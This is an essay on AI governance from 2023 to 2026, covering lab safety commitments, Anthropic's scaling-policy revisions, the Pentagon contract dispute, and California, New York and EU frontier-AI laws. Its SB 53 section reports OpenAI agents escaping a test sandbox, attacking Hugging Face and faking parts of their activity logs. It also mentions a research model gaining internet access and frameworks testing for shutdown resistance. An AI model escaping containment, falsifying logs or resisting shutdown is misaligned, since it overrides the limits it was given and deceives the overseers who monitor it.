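Britain's Conservative government founded its own AI Safety Institute in November 2023, and Labour kept the institute after winning the July 2024 election. In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute and said it would not work on bias or free speech. A centre-left government therefore dropped the word "safety" more than three months before Lutnick did. British ministers may have been responding to Washington, so this isn't a fully independent case.

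The British institute continued its technical work, and Anthropic's June statement lists it among the bodies that tested Fable's safeguards before the launch. Labour had promised binding rules for the companies that make the most powerful models, but by the end of 2025 it had not introduced a bill.

In Canada, a commitment to regulate AI failed even though the same party stayed in power. Justin Trudeau's Liberal government introduced a bill in June 2022 that would have regulated high-impact AI systems. The bill was still in committee in January 2025, when Trudeau announced his resignation and the parliamentary session ended, which cancelled it. The Liberals won the April election under Mark Carney, and his AI minister, Evan Solomon, chose not to reintroduce the bill unchanged. Canada's AI safety institute, which Trudeau's government had launched two months before he announced his resignation,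 continued to operate.

The retreat from binding rules in 2025 therefore extended beyond the United States and beyond right-wing governments. In all three countries, the national testing body survived while general duties on AI developers either ended or never became law. Two foreign cases can't establish why, but a likely reason is that companies have little cause to fight a body that tests their models by agreement.

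## What the labs did with their own commitments

The White House reversed its AI policy in 2025 and partly reversed it again in 2026. During this time, the labs were free to keep, loosen or drop their own promises. Several loosened them soon after Trump took office. But some of the loosening began under Biden, and Anthropic announced one of the more expensive restraints of the period in November 2026, while Trump was still president.

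### The 2023 White House pledges

Each company that signed the Biden White House's eight pledges promised to test its models for dangerous abilities, share information about risks, protect unreleased model weights, reward outsiders who found flaws, label AI-generated sound and images, publish what its models could and couldn't do, study risks to society, and apply AI to large problems such as cancer and climate change. Apple joined the original fifteen signatories in July 2024.

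The companies said they intended to follow the pledges until regulations covering the same issues came into force. The pledges had no end date and did not depend on who was president, so they did not lapse when Biden left office. Congress has not passed such regulations. The clause leaves open whether a state or European law would count.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 signatories against 30 yes-or-no criteria based on the eight promises. Two researchers scored each company independently, agreed on 76% of the scores, and settled the rest in discussion with their colleagues. The average company met 53% of the criteria. OpenAI met 83%, Anthropic 80%, Google 77% and Microsoft 73%, while Apple met 13%.

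The companies did worst on protecting model weights. Wang and colleagues report an average of 17% in their abstract but 22.9% in their results section. The higher figure can't be right, because eleven of the 16 companies scored zero and none of the other five met all three criteria, so the average could be at most 21% (10 out of 48). The average for rewarding outsiders who report flaws was 34%. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got credit for sharing information with the government, because they had agreed to let the AI Safety Institute test their models.

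A zero means only that the researchers found no public evidence from the company that it had kept that part of the pledge. Only the pledge on public reporting required companies to publish such evidence, and a lab has good reason not to describe its security measures. The scores can also be too high. The pledge to label AI-generated media had the highest average, 92%, partly because companies that made no audio or image models got full marks.

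The scores are based on information published up to December 31, 2024, three weeks before Trump's inauguration, so they provide a baseline for the change of government but can't show its effect. Repeating the exercise with the same 30 criteria would be the most direct way to measure that effect.

Soon after the 2024 election, FedScoop asked all 16 companies whether they would stick to the pledges (*Where Biden's voluntary AI commitments go from here*). Inflection AI and Scale AI said they would, and Nvidia said its position had not changed. Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment. OpenAI, Amazon, IBM and Salesforce sent general statements, and IBM used its statement to oppose mandatory outside audits. FedScoop published no answer from the other seven.

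These answers are weak evidence of what the companies were doing. Inflection and Scale AI each scored 37% in Wang and colleagues' study, less than half Anthropic's score. Some of the silence may have been tactful, since a company hoping to work with Trump had little to gain by publicly praising Biden's pledges.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published the first frontier safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy grouped safeguards into numbered AI Safety Levels and tied each level to what a model could do. A model that could help someone with basic scientific training make a biological weapon, for instance, would need Level 3, which includes filters on dangerous requests and stronger protection for the weights. Anthropic promised to pause training or delay release if its models reached a threshold before the matching safeguards were ready,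 regardless of what its rivals did.

The company has revised the policy eight times. The most important changes for durability were these:

| Version | Main changes | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | A model's ability to survive and copy itself leads to more tests instead of automatically requiring stricter safeguards; full evaluations can be six months apart instead of three; a new threshold covers AI that speeds up AI research | Looser in two ways, stricter in one |
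| 2.2, May 2025 | Level 3 security no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders | Looser |
| 3.0, February 2026 | The promise to pause depends on competitors; the company must publish regular risk reports | Looser on pausing, stricter on disclosure |
| 3.4, July 2026 | New definitions of the thresholds for biological weapons and automated research | Mixed |

The effect of a revision can be hard to judge, as with the biological weapons threshold. In February it covered models that could "significantly help" a team cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19. In July the damage only had to be comparable to COVID-19 or worse, which made the threshold stricter, but the model had to be able to stand in for one of a few hundred leading specialists, which probably made it looser.

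#### What replaced the promise

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" the industry-wide measures "unilaterally." The company has replaced its old promise with published safety goals and grades its own progress toward them. It also issues a report on its models' risks every three to six months. An outside expert must review that report if it covers a highly capable model and leaves out important information.

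Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model in two situations. If it has a clear lead over every competitor, it will wait until it has a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. If all its competitors with such models have strong safeguards, it will wait until its own are at least as good.

Anthropic's promise to delay does not apply if it has no clear lead and even one of its competitors is careless. This may well be the usual situation, since Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says that American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. If the company justifies going ahead mainly by the risks that others would create anyway, it has to explain this in its report and get approval from its board and from a separate body of trustees.

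#### The company's three reasons

In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) wrote that the evidence of risk was ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results didn't show that the risk was high either. The company supported a laboratory trial to find out more, but such trials take so long that more powerful models are available before they end.

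The company also blamed "an anti-regulatory political climate". It had hoped governments would see the danger and help by the time the most demanding safeguards became necessary, but federal policy had moved towards competitiveness and economic growth.

Its remaining reason was that no lab could provide some of those safeguards on its own. It cited a report in which RAND, a research institute, judged that protecting model weights from the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

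The remark about politics is rare direct evidence that a lab's expectations about government can change its commitments before any law does. Anthropic had counted on governments to impose similar requirements on all labs. When that looked unlikely, it withdrew its promise to meet them alone. But a government more willing to regulate would have helped mainly by binding Anthropic's rivals, so the effects of politics and competition are hard to separate here.

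#### Objections and replies

The argument from ambiguity is weaker than it looks, because Anthropic had already adopted Level 3 safeguards as a precaution, without proof that its models had crossed the threshold. Ambiguity did make it harder to persuade other companies and governments to act.

Chris Painter of METR told Time magazine that he worried about danger increasing gradually, with no single moment that sets off an alarm. A fixed threshold can provide such a moment, even if the company has to guess when it has crossed the threshold.

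Critics can also object that a voluntary promise matters most when the government isn't regulating, so a government's failure to regulate is an odd reason to weaken one. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in the same magazine that the company would help nobody by stopping training models while its competitors raced ahead. The policy also states that the developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace.

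This disagreement depends largely on whether rivals would copy a pause. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months of Anthropic's, and some companies copied its biological weapons filters. But a company gives up much less by adopting those measures than by pausing, so rivals might copy a filter and still use a competitor's pause to get ahead.

The argument resumed in October 2026, when the AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin published a list of complaints about Anthropic's conduct. He accused the company of quietly changing its safety commitments and of handing much of its research to its own models, according to *Anthropic CEO长文硬刚* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元. Amodei answered with a list of decisions that had lost the company money or part of its lead. In the best-known case, according to Constantin's *I take responsibility* (2026), Anthropic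 held back Mythos for four months.

That is evidence of restraint, but it doesn't resolve the complaint about changed commitments, because a company can act cautiously in one case and still reserve the right not to in the next. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, concludes that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing when it hurts the company and sometimes doesn't, and that circumstances sometimes force its decisions in ways outsiders can't easily see.

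### The delays of November 2026

In June 2026 Anthropic was still arguing against pausing alone. It held that a pause by one lab would only change who was in the lead, and that a credible slowdown needed several labs in several countries to stop together and check on one another (Quartz, 2026). By September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) was calling on the industry to slow down, partly because AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer.

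On November 30 he announced that the company had taken several steps by itself. News reports tended to run them together. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, described a six-week delay to a release, but IANS's *Anthropic delays next AI model for safety work* (2026) correctly separates three measures:

- **Training.** Anthropic moved the start of pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model from November to January.
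- **Release.** It paused the general release of new frontier models because its *misuse classifiers*, the filters that detect dangerous requests, were not good enough for more capable models.
- **Internal use.** It limited its own employees' use of one frontier model while it continued testing and improved its monitoring.

Amodei disclosed the release pause on November 30 and said it had begun "recently". He did not say in that passage which models it covered. Anthropic had announced two new models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, on November 9.

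Anthropic said it needed the extra weeks before training mainly to protect its weights from theft and improve *alignment*, which is how reliably a model behaves as its developers intend. According to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), no security incident prompted the decision, and the company will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January. It also plans to try waiting 14 days after training each leading model before using it to develop better ones. Amodei wants the whole industry to wait 60 to 90 days.

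#### How much the delays cost

Forum readers discussing StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether the delay was real. One suggested that Anthropic might have just finished pretraining some models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of their training anyway. Outsiders can't easily rule this out, because only the company knows its original schedule.

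The staff changes are harder to explain that way. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical employees to safety and security work indefinitely, and was moving more than 100 others, including senior leaders. This takes people away from making its models more capable.

The share price closed 15.9% higher that day, which does not suggest that investors expected the delay to be expensive. They may have thought that caution reduced the risk of an accident or a harsh law, or they may have been reacting to something else.

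Some critics think the steps are much too small. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) welcomes them but argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, and probably an agreement with China. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate. Amodei thinks a full pause is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

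#### Whether the election had anything to do with it

The announcement came 27 days after Democrats won Congress, and the delay will end around the time the new members take their seats. One commenter on the forum found this suspicious. A lab that expected new rules might well want to look responsible or have its safeguards ready early.

But Amodei's first essay on slowing down appeared about seven weeks before the vote, so the election result can't explain the change in his position, though the expected result might. Johnson notes that Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, said in September that regulating AI would be a top priority if his party won. The technical explanation has better support, because METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier and attributed much of the speed-up to AI's help with the research.

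Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also sets a threshold for the pace of research, which the company crosses if it observes or expects AI to double the rate of progress. Anthropic said in an amended securities filing on November 10 that it had met this threshold, based on what it expected from future models. The company's duties to delay might therefore have applied, but in the paragraph announcing the training delay, Amodei presents it as a recent decision and cites no clause of the policy.

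The November delays were therefore safer conduct, but they came with no new commitment. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, says the company hopes to formalise its new practices over time. Until it does, it can easily end them.

### OpenAI and Google

OpenAI made its safeguards partly dependent on competitors ten months before Anthropic did. In April 2025 it revised its frontier safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, so that it can adjust its requirements if another lab releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the situation has changed. It must also announce the adjustment publicly, judge that the adjustment won't meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards stronger than the other lab's.

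OpenAI's clause is narrower than Anthropic's. OpenAI keeps its requirements until a rival has released a dangerous system, whereas Anthropic has no duty to delay unless it is clearly ahead or all its relevant competitors are careful. But OpenAI itself decides whether it has met its conditions.

In 2026 OpenAI tightened some of its practices after problems with its models. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published that November, the company said it had paused training and testing its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited internet access. It now trains frontier models without a live internet connection. It also requires a review before a model moves from research to staff use, and another before release.

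On February 4, 2025, two weeks after Trump's inauguration, Google removed its list of AI applications it would not pursue, which included weapons and surveillance that violated international norms. It had made the list in 2018, after employees protested against its work on a Pentagon project that used AI to analyse drone footage. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice-president, wrote that countries were competing for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead.

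Other companies had already moved in the same direction under Biden, so the change may not have had a political cause, even though its date suggests one. OpenAI removed a general ban on military uses from its usage policy in January 2024, and Meta opened its Llama models to US defence agencies the day before the November 2024 election. Military demand was evidently enough to change a lab's policy without a new president.

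In February 2025 Google dropped a limit on what customers could do with its technology. But that September, Google DeepMind expanded the risks it tests for, extending its frontier safety framework to cover models that could manipulate people on a large scale and models that might resist attempts to shut them down.

### The Pentagon's demand

Anthropic's limits on military use survived much more direct pressure than Google's faced. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Anthropic's terms barred the military from using its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that select and attack targets without human involvement. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told officials to put language allowing "any lawful use" into the department's AI contracts.

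Hegseth met Amodei on February 24 and gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, the Pentagon could cancel the contract, label the company a supply chain risk to the military, or use the Defense Production Act to force it to cooperate. The label would stop military contractors from using Anthropic's models in their Pentagon work. Amodei refused. He argued that AI could be used to assemble scattered data about citizens in ways the law did not yet address, and that current models were not reliable enough to control weapons on their own.

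On February 27 Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, with up to six months to phase them out, and Hegseth announced the supply chain label. Anthropic sued in March and told the court that the government's actions could cost it billions of dollars in revenue.

On March 26 Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, temporarily blocked Trump's order and one version of the label, finding that the government had probably punished Anthropic for speaking publicly about the dispute. But on April 8 an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a second version, which was based on a different law. Anthropic therefore remained shut out of Pentagon contracts, although other agencies could use its models.

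Its rivals were more accommodating. xAI had already accepted the "lawful use" standard for classified work. OpenAI announced an agreement within hours of Trump's order. It said the contract ruled out mass domestic surveillance and using its models to direct autonomous weapons. But OpenAI also accepted all lawful purposes, which left much of the protection dependent on existing laws and Pentagon policy. After criticism from users and employees, Sam Altman admitted that OpenAI had rushed the deal, and the company added more explicit wording on surveillance.

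Anthropic kept its two limits through both rulings. This is stronger evidence of commitment than a published policy, because the company lost a large customer by keeping them. But the Pentagon could still buy AI elsewhere on broader terms, so the limits protected the public less than they would have if every lab had kept them.

The same administration signed the original contract and later tried to change it, so a lab that had prepared only for elections would not have been ready.

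Anthropic's new policy, which omits the old promise to pause, took effect on the day Hegseth met Amodei. The timing is probably a coincidence rather than a sign that the company gave way under pressure. The new policy didn't change the military limits, and Amodei refused to drop them two days later. Anthropic also published its first risk report with the policy, and it can't have prepared that report in a few days.

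### Spending on elections

Labs and their investors have also tried to influence who writes the rules. Leading the Future is a super PAC, a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums if it doesn't coordinate with candidates. Its backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who gave his own money. The group raised about $125 million in 2025. It wants one national AI framework in place of separate state laws. It campaigned against Alex Bores, a New York legislator running for Congress who had sponsored the state's AI safety bill.

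In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Meta committed about $65 million that year, mainly to state races.

This spending fits the prediction that some labs will try to shape the rules instead of waiting for them. That prediction was about labs with costly safeguards, but a lab that expects to move faster without new rules has just as much reason to spend. Public First Action's aims match what Anthropic had long said it wanted from governments, so the donation doesn't show whether Anthropic acted more from principle or from self-interest.

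After the midterms, Hashim judged that the groups funded by the AI industry had done badly. Money may have influenced some races, but voters were also angry about data centres, and the president's party usually loses seats in midterms.

The donations also complicate research. Studies of investment around elections assume that firms don't influence the result. If a lab helps fund a candidate's winning campaign and then changes its safety policy, the election may not be an independent cause of the change.

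### Politics, competition, technical findings or profit

A company's stated reason is useful evidence, but a company would rather blame a careless rival than admit it wants more revenue. The reason is more convincing if the timing supports it and other explanations fit the facts poorly.

| Change | Best-supported cause | Evidence | What the dates can't settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic narrows its security standard, May 2025 | Technical difficulty or commercial interest | Eight days later it released its first model that needed the standard | Whether it found the requirement unreasonable or merely inconvenient |
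| OpenAI's clause on rivals, April 2025 | Competition | A rival's release is the trigger | Whether Trump's deregulation made the clause easier to adopt |
| Google drops its weapons pledge, February 2025 | Commercial interest | OpenAI and Meta had already opened up to military customers | Whether the new president affected the timing |
| Anthropic makes its pause conditional, February 2026 | Competition, reinforced by politics | The company's own explanation | Whether it would have done the same under a government that planned to regulate |
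| OpenAI tightens control of training, autumn 2026 | Technical findings | A model had gained access to the internet | Whether the coming election added pressure |
| Anthropic delays training and releases, autumn 2026 | Technical findings | Faster progress and inadequate filters | Whether it expected a stricter Congress |

Competition is the best-supported reason for the weakening of promises to pause, because both OpenAI and Anthropic refer to their rivals in the text. Technical findings have led to both less and more caution. Anthropic justified a looser policy in February partly by citing uncertain test results, but it slowed down in the autumn because of weak filters and faster progress.

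Commercial interest is the hardest cause to test because it is compatible with almost every row of the table. A weaker promise saves money, and a well-publicised delay can attract employees and customers. The Pentagon dispute is the best evidence against a purely commercial explanation, although Anthropic may have expected its refusal to help its reputation.

Anthropic named politics as a reason for its February revision, so politics clearly mattered. Nobody can yet say how much, but the company's next revision may help show it. If the political climate was the main obstacle to keeping its old promise, Anthropic should be more willing to restore that promise once Congress wants to regulate AI, even before a law passes. If the main obstacle was competition, the company will probably wait until the law binds its rivals too.

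## Legal and corporate means of making a commitment last

When Anthropic, OpenAI and Google loosened their safety policies in 2024 and 2025, no US law required them to have such a policy or follow it. Since January 2026, California has been able to fine a large lab that breaks its own published framework, and New York and the European Union have adopted related rules. A company can also bind itself through its ownership, its statements to investors or its contracts.

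### What SB 53 requires

California's Senate Bill 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), applies to companies that train general-purpose models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, the same threshold as Biden's order. It places the heaviest duties on "large" developers, whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million.

A large developer must write, publish and follow a framework covering ten subjects, including its danger thresholds, its use of outside assessors, the security of its model weights, and the risks of models that only its own staff use. With each new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular confidential summaries of the risks from internal use, and report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days.

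Only the state's attorney general can sue for a breach of these duties, and the penalty is at most $1 million per violation. That is 0.2% of a year's revenue for the smallest company in the "large" category, and a far smaller share for the leading labs. An earlier version of the bill required yearly outside audits from 2030, according to a committee analysis for the California Assembly, but the final law requires none. Amendments also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million, according to a later analysis for the California Legislature.

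### Breaking a framework and weakening one

SB 53 lets a lab weaken its framework. It penalises a lab only for breaking its current framework, hiding a change, or misleading people about either.

Suppose a lab promises in its framework that, before each release, outsiders will test whether the new model can help with biological weapons. If the lab skips the test, it breaks the law. But it can lawfully release the same untested model if it first deletes the promise, publishes the new version of the framework and gives a reason for the change.

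SB 53 requires a lab to give a reason only for a "material modification" to its framework, a term the law does not define (DLA Piper, 2025). The reason does not have to be a good one, though the lab may not make materially false or misleading statements about how it manages catastrophic risk. The lab has 30 days to publish the change, and the text does not require it to publish before acting on it. In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed its security standard eight days before releasing the first model that needed it. A lab that did this under SB 53 could arguably publish its reasons as late as 22 days after the release. A court might still hold the lab to the old version until it published the new one, because the law requires a developer to follow the framework it publishes.

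SB 53 does not let a lab abandon its framework or leave out any of the ten subjects. If a lab replaced a file with materially different text, as Zhu found companies had quietly done before, it would now have to publish a justification. But this duty did not prevent the most prominent weakening of the year. In February 2026, when SB 53 was already in force, Anthropic dropped its unconditional promise to pause and published its reasons.

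### The first year of enforcement

A lab can also keep the wording of a commitment but change how it interprets it. OpenAI's framework called for extra safeguards against deception and sabotage in models with a high capacity for cyberattacks. In February 2026 the company placed GPT-5.3-Codex in that category and released it without those safeguards. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reports that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, called this a breach. OpenAI replied that its wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards were necessary only for models that could also work alone for long periods. It believed GPT-5.3-Codex could not do so.

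The group's founder, Tyler Johnston, found the alleged violation embarrassing because the law requires so little. A company can choose its own plan and change it "as needed", but it can't violate the plan or lie about it. The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny that it was investigating.

SB 53 faced a larger test in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped a testing environment and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. At an August hearing, a state official said the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under the law, according to Mission Local. Most of the law's definitions of a critical incident require a death, an injury, or harm on the scale of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage.

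KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* offers another explanation, that the law excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. The exclusion in the text is narrower. A model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring can count as an incident even if nobody is hurt, unless this happens in an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". OpenAI was testing hacking ability, and METR found that the agents had faked parts of their activity logs. A stricter official could perhaps have demanded a report if the deception also showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A change of governor could therefore change what the law requires in practice, even if its text stays the same.

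California Attorney General Rob Bonta served OpenAI with a subpoena in September, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He announced a lawsuit on November 16. The suit accuses the company of obstructing the state's investigations and developing dangerous models without adequate safeguards, according to CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026).

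The first page of the state's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53. The state alleges that OpenAI assured the public it tested models under strict control, then broke its own internal policies. It also says OpenAI recently admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If the state wins on the claim about OpenAI's assurances, a lab's public assurances will be enforceable under ordinary consumer law, including in states with similar rules against deception but no AI law.

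### New York's RAISE Act

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would rewrite parts of it. She objected that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). On March 27, 2026, she signed the final version, which is closer to California's law than the original. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, so it has no enforcement record yet.

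New York's RAISE Act will require large developers to "implement, publish, and adhere to" a framework, according to the law firm Davis Polk. As in California, the law binds a lab to its own framework but sets no minimum standard for the framework. According to Mondaq, the original penalties were up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, and the governor's office announced $1 million and $3 million instead. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* puts the final cap at $1 million per violation.

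The main difference, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), is a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services that can make rules under the Act. The office could tighten vague requirements without a new law, and a later governor's appointees could loosen them the same way, though only through a rule-making process.

Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law, which the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with the other two.

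### The EU AI Act and its code of practice

The European Union's AI Act sets duties that do not depend on what a lab has promised. Article 55 requires the developer of a general-purpose model with "systemic risk" to evaluate the model, assess and reduce that risk, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The Act presumes that a model carries such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's figure. A lab that weakened its framework until it no longer dealt with a serious risk would therefore break the Act, even if it followed the new framework.

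The code of practice explains how to meet these duties. A lab that signs it agrees to keep its framework at least in line with the state of the art and to record how and why each version changed. It must also send an unredacted copy of each update within five business days to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. Much of this information goes only to the regulator, whereas California's law relies more on publication (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). Signing is voluntary, but companies that don't sign still have to comply with the Act by other means. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

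| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duties begin | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025, with fines possible from August 2026 |
| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million per violation, according to Morrison Foerster | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Enforcer | Attorney general | Attorney general and a new state office | European Commission |
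| Can a lab lower its own standard? | Yes, with published reasons | Apparently yes | Only if it still meets the Act's duties |

For a lab with revenue of $50 billion, the EU's maximum fine would be $1.5 billion. The Commission might not impose one, because the terms "systemic risk" and "state of the art" leave it a lot of discretion.

European rules can also be delayed. The code appeared in July 2025, two months late and three weeks before the duties on general-purpose models began. That month the Commission rejected calls from dozens of European companies to postpone the Act. In November, with no change of leadership, it proposed postponing the Act's separate rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, from August 2026 to as late as December 2027. The European Parliament and the member states' governments both backed a delay in March 2026. The delay does not change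 the starting dates for general-purpose models, so it gives labs no extra time to comply.

The EU AI Act doesn't lapse when the American government changes, so it is a useful backstop for labs that sell the same model everywhere. But an American president can threaten tariffs over it, and a lab can withhold a model from Europe.

### What a federal law could do to state rules

Congress can set a *floor*, which lets states demand more, or a *ceiling*, which prevents them from doing so. California's SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it or where it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a lab and a federal agency. An administration might therefore be able to override the state's disclosure duty without a vote in Congress by signing a contract that requires certain test results to stay secret.

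Another clause lets the Office of Emergency Services designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document on incident reporting that is at least as strict as California's own rules. A lab may then choose to follow the federal standard, but if it makes that choice and doesn't meet the standard, it violates California law. If the federal government later weakens the standard, the state must end the designation, and California's own reporting duty applies again. Few clauses in any AI law provide for political turnover, and this one covers only incident reports.

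A federal ceiling is most dangerous when the federal government stops enforcing its own law. The state rules would generally revive if Congress repealed that law, but if a new administration merely neglected it, the state rules would remain preempted and neither government would enforce rules against the labs. Suppose that in a given year there is a 50% chance that federal officials are willing to enforce their rules and an independent 80% chance that California is. The chance that a lab faces at least one willing enforcer is then 90% if both sets of rules apply, but 50% under a federal ceiling.

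Courts can also strike down state rules. In December 2025, xAI sued to block a different California law, which requires companies to describe their training data, arguing that it unconstitutionally forces them to reveal trade secrets (Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025)). SB 53 lets companies redact trade secrets, which should make it harder to challenge on those grounds.

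### The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft

In July 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act, the main AI safety bill in the House. In October, Politico published a confidential draft of a rival bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress.

*Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic's draft would preempt state laws on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. These requirements are the core of SB 53 and the RAISE Act. The draft would leave state laws on child safety and civil rights in place. The FRONTIER Act would evidently override some state laws too, since Hashim forecast that a stronger bill in 2027 would override fewer of them.

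Critics focused on what the public would get in exchange for losing the state laws. Under Anthropic's draft, evaluators would register with the Commerce Department but would not need a licence, and the labs could pay them. Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI predicted that evaluators would compete to offer the easiest checks at the lowest price. The department could block a model only by persuading a federal court that the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing more than $1 billion in damage. Hashim judged the draft weaker than the FRONTIER Act in both its standards for evaluators and the government's power to stop a model.

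Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, answered the critics in a post quoted at length in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026). He wrote that Congress should override state safety laws only if it passes a very strong federal standard, and that some members have deep reservations about a bill that doesn't limit regulation at either the state or the federal level. He said the company would revise the draft to clarify that states could still set standards for evaluators and regulate a lab's ability to shut down a model. He defended the court-order requirement as a guard against abuse, and said the risk thresholds came from California law.

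Mowshowitz replied that the draft fell far short of a very strong standard, and that the government should be able to take a dangerous model offline first and argue in court afterwards. Cimino is right that such a power invites abuse, and Anthropic had faced something close to it in June. But a court can reverse a mistaken shutdown within days, while a model's escape may be irreversible. Giving the power to a single federal agency is harder to defend. Stanciuc reports that the draft bars any other agency or official from suspending a model, so a Commerce Department that didn't want to act could leave the power unused for four years. Cimino says the government would keep its existing powers, such as export controls, but the president's appointees control those too.

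### Binding the company from inside

A company can give outsiders some power over its commitments without waiting for a law.

| Means | Who could enforce it | What a hostile government could do |
|---|---|---|
| Trust or nonprofit that chooses directors | Trustees or the nonprofit's board, and sometimes shareholders or a state attorney general | Punish the company until its board gives way |
| Statements to investors | The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and investors | Stop the SEC from acting, though investors could still sue |
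| Contract with a customer or auditor | The other party | Threaten either party, or cancel the contract if it is the customer |
| Protected staff reports | The employee, in court | Ignore reports to federal agencies, or have Congress preempt the state law |

#### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the company's board. Its trustees may not directly own the company's stock, so a rising share price doesn't directly benefit them. In its October 2026 filing to go public, Anthropic set no end date for the trust's powers but allowed for amendments. When the company first described the trust in 2023, it said a sufficiently large supermajority of shareholders could change it without the trustees' consent. The founders' holding company has 50.1% of the votes on almost every other matter, which protects the company from a takeover but leaves ordinary shareholders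 with little say.

The trust protects Anthropic's mission as the trustees understand it, but not necessarily any particular promise. It was already in place when the company made its existing promise to pause depend on what competitors do.

Anthropic is also a *public benefit corporation*, whose directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose. Under Delaware law, shareholders in a listed company of this kind can sue to enforce that duty if they hold at least 2% of its shares or $2 million of its stock, whichever is less. At the offer price of $83, $2 million is about 24,000 shares. But judges give directors wide latitude, and members of the public who stand to be harmed can't sue under this law.

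OpenAI's nonprofit foundation controls its business, but California also has some say. The state had the power to challenge the company's restructuring in 2025 and used it to bargain. Attorney General Bonta secured concessions to ensure that "safety will be prioritized", according to his office's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025). A year later he sued the company for putting growth ahead of safety, so they evidently didn't settle the matter. The attorney general is also elected, and a successor may care less about enforcing the concessions.

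#### Statements to investors

A company that sells shares to the public is liable for material falsehoods or omissions in its registration documents, and investors don't have to prove that it meant to deceive them. A 1995 law shields many honest forecasts, but not those in an initial public offering. When Anthropic told investors in November that it had met its policy's threshold for accelerated research, it therefore took on more legal risk than if it had said the same thing on its website.

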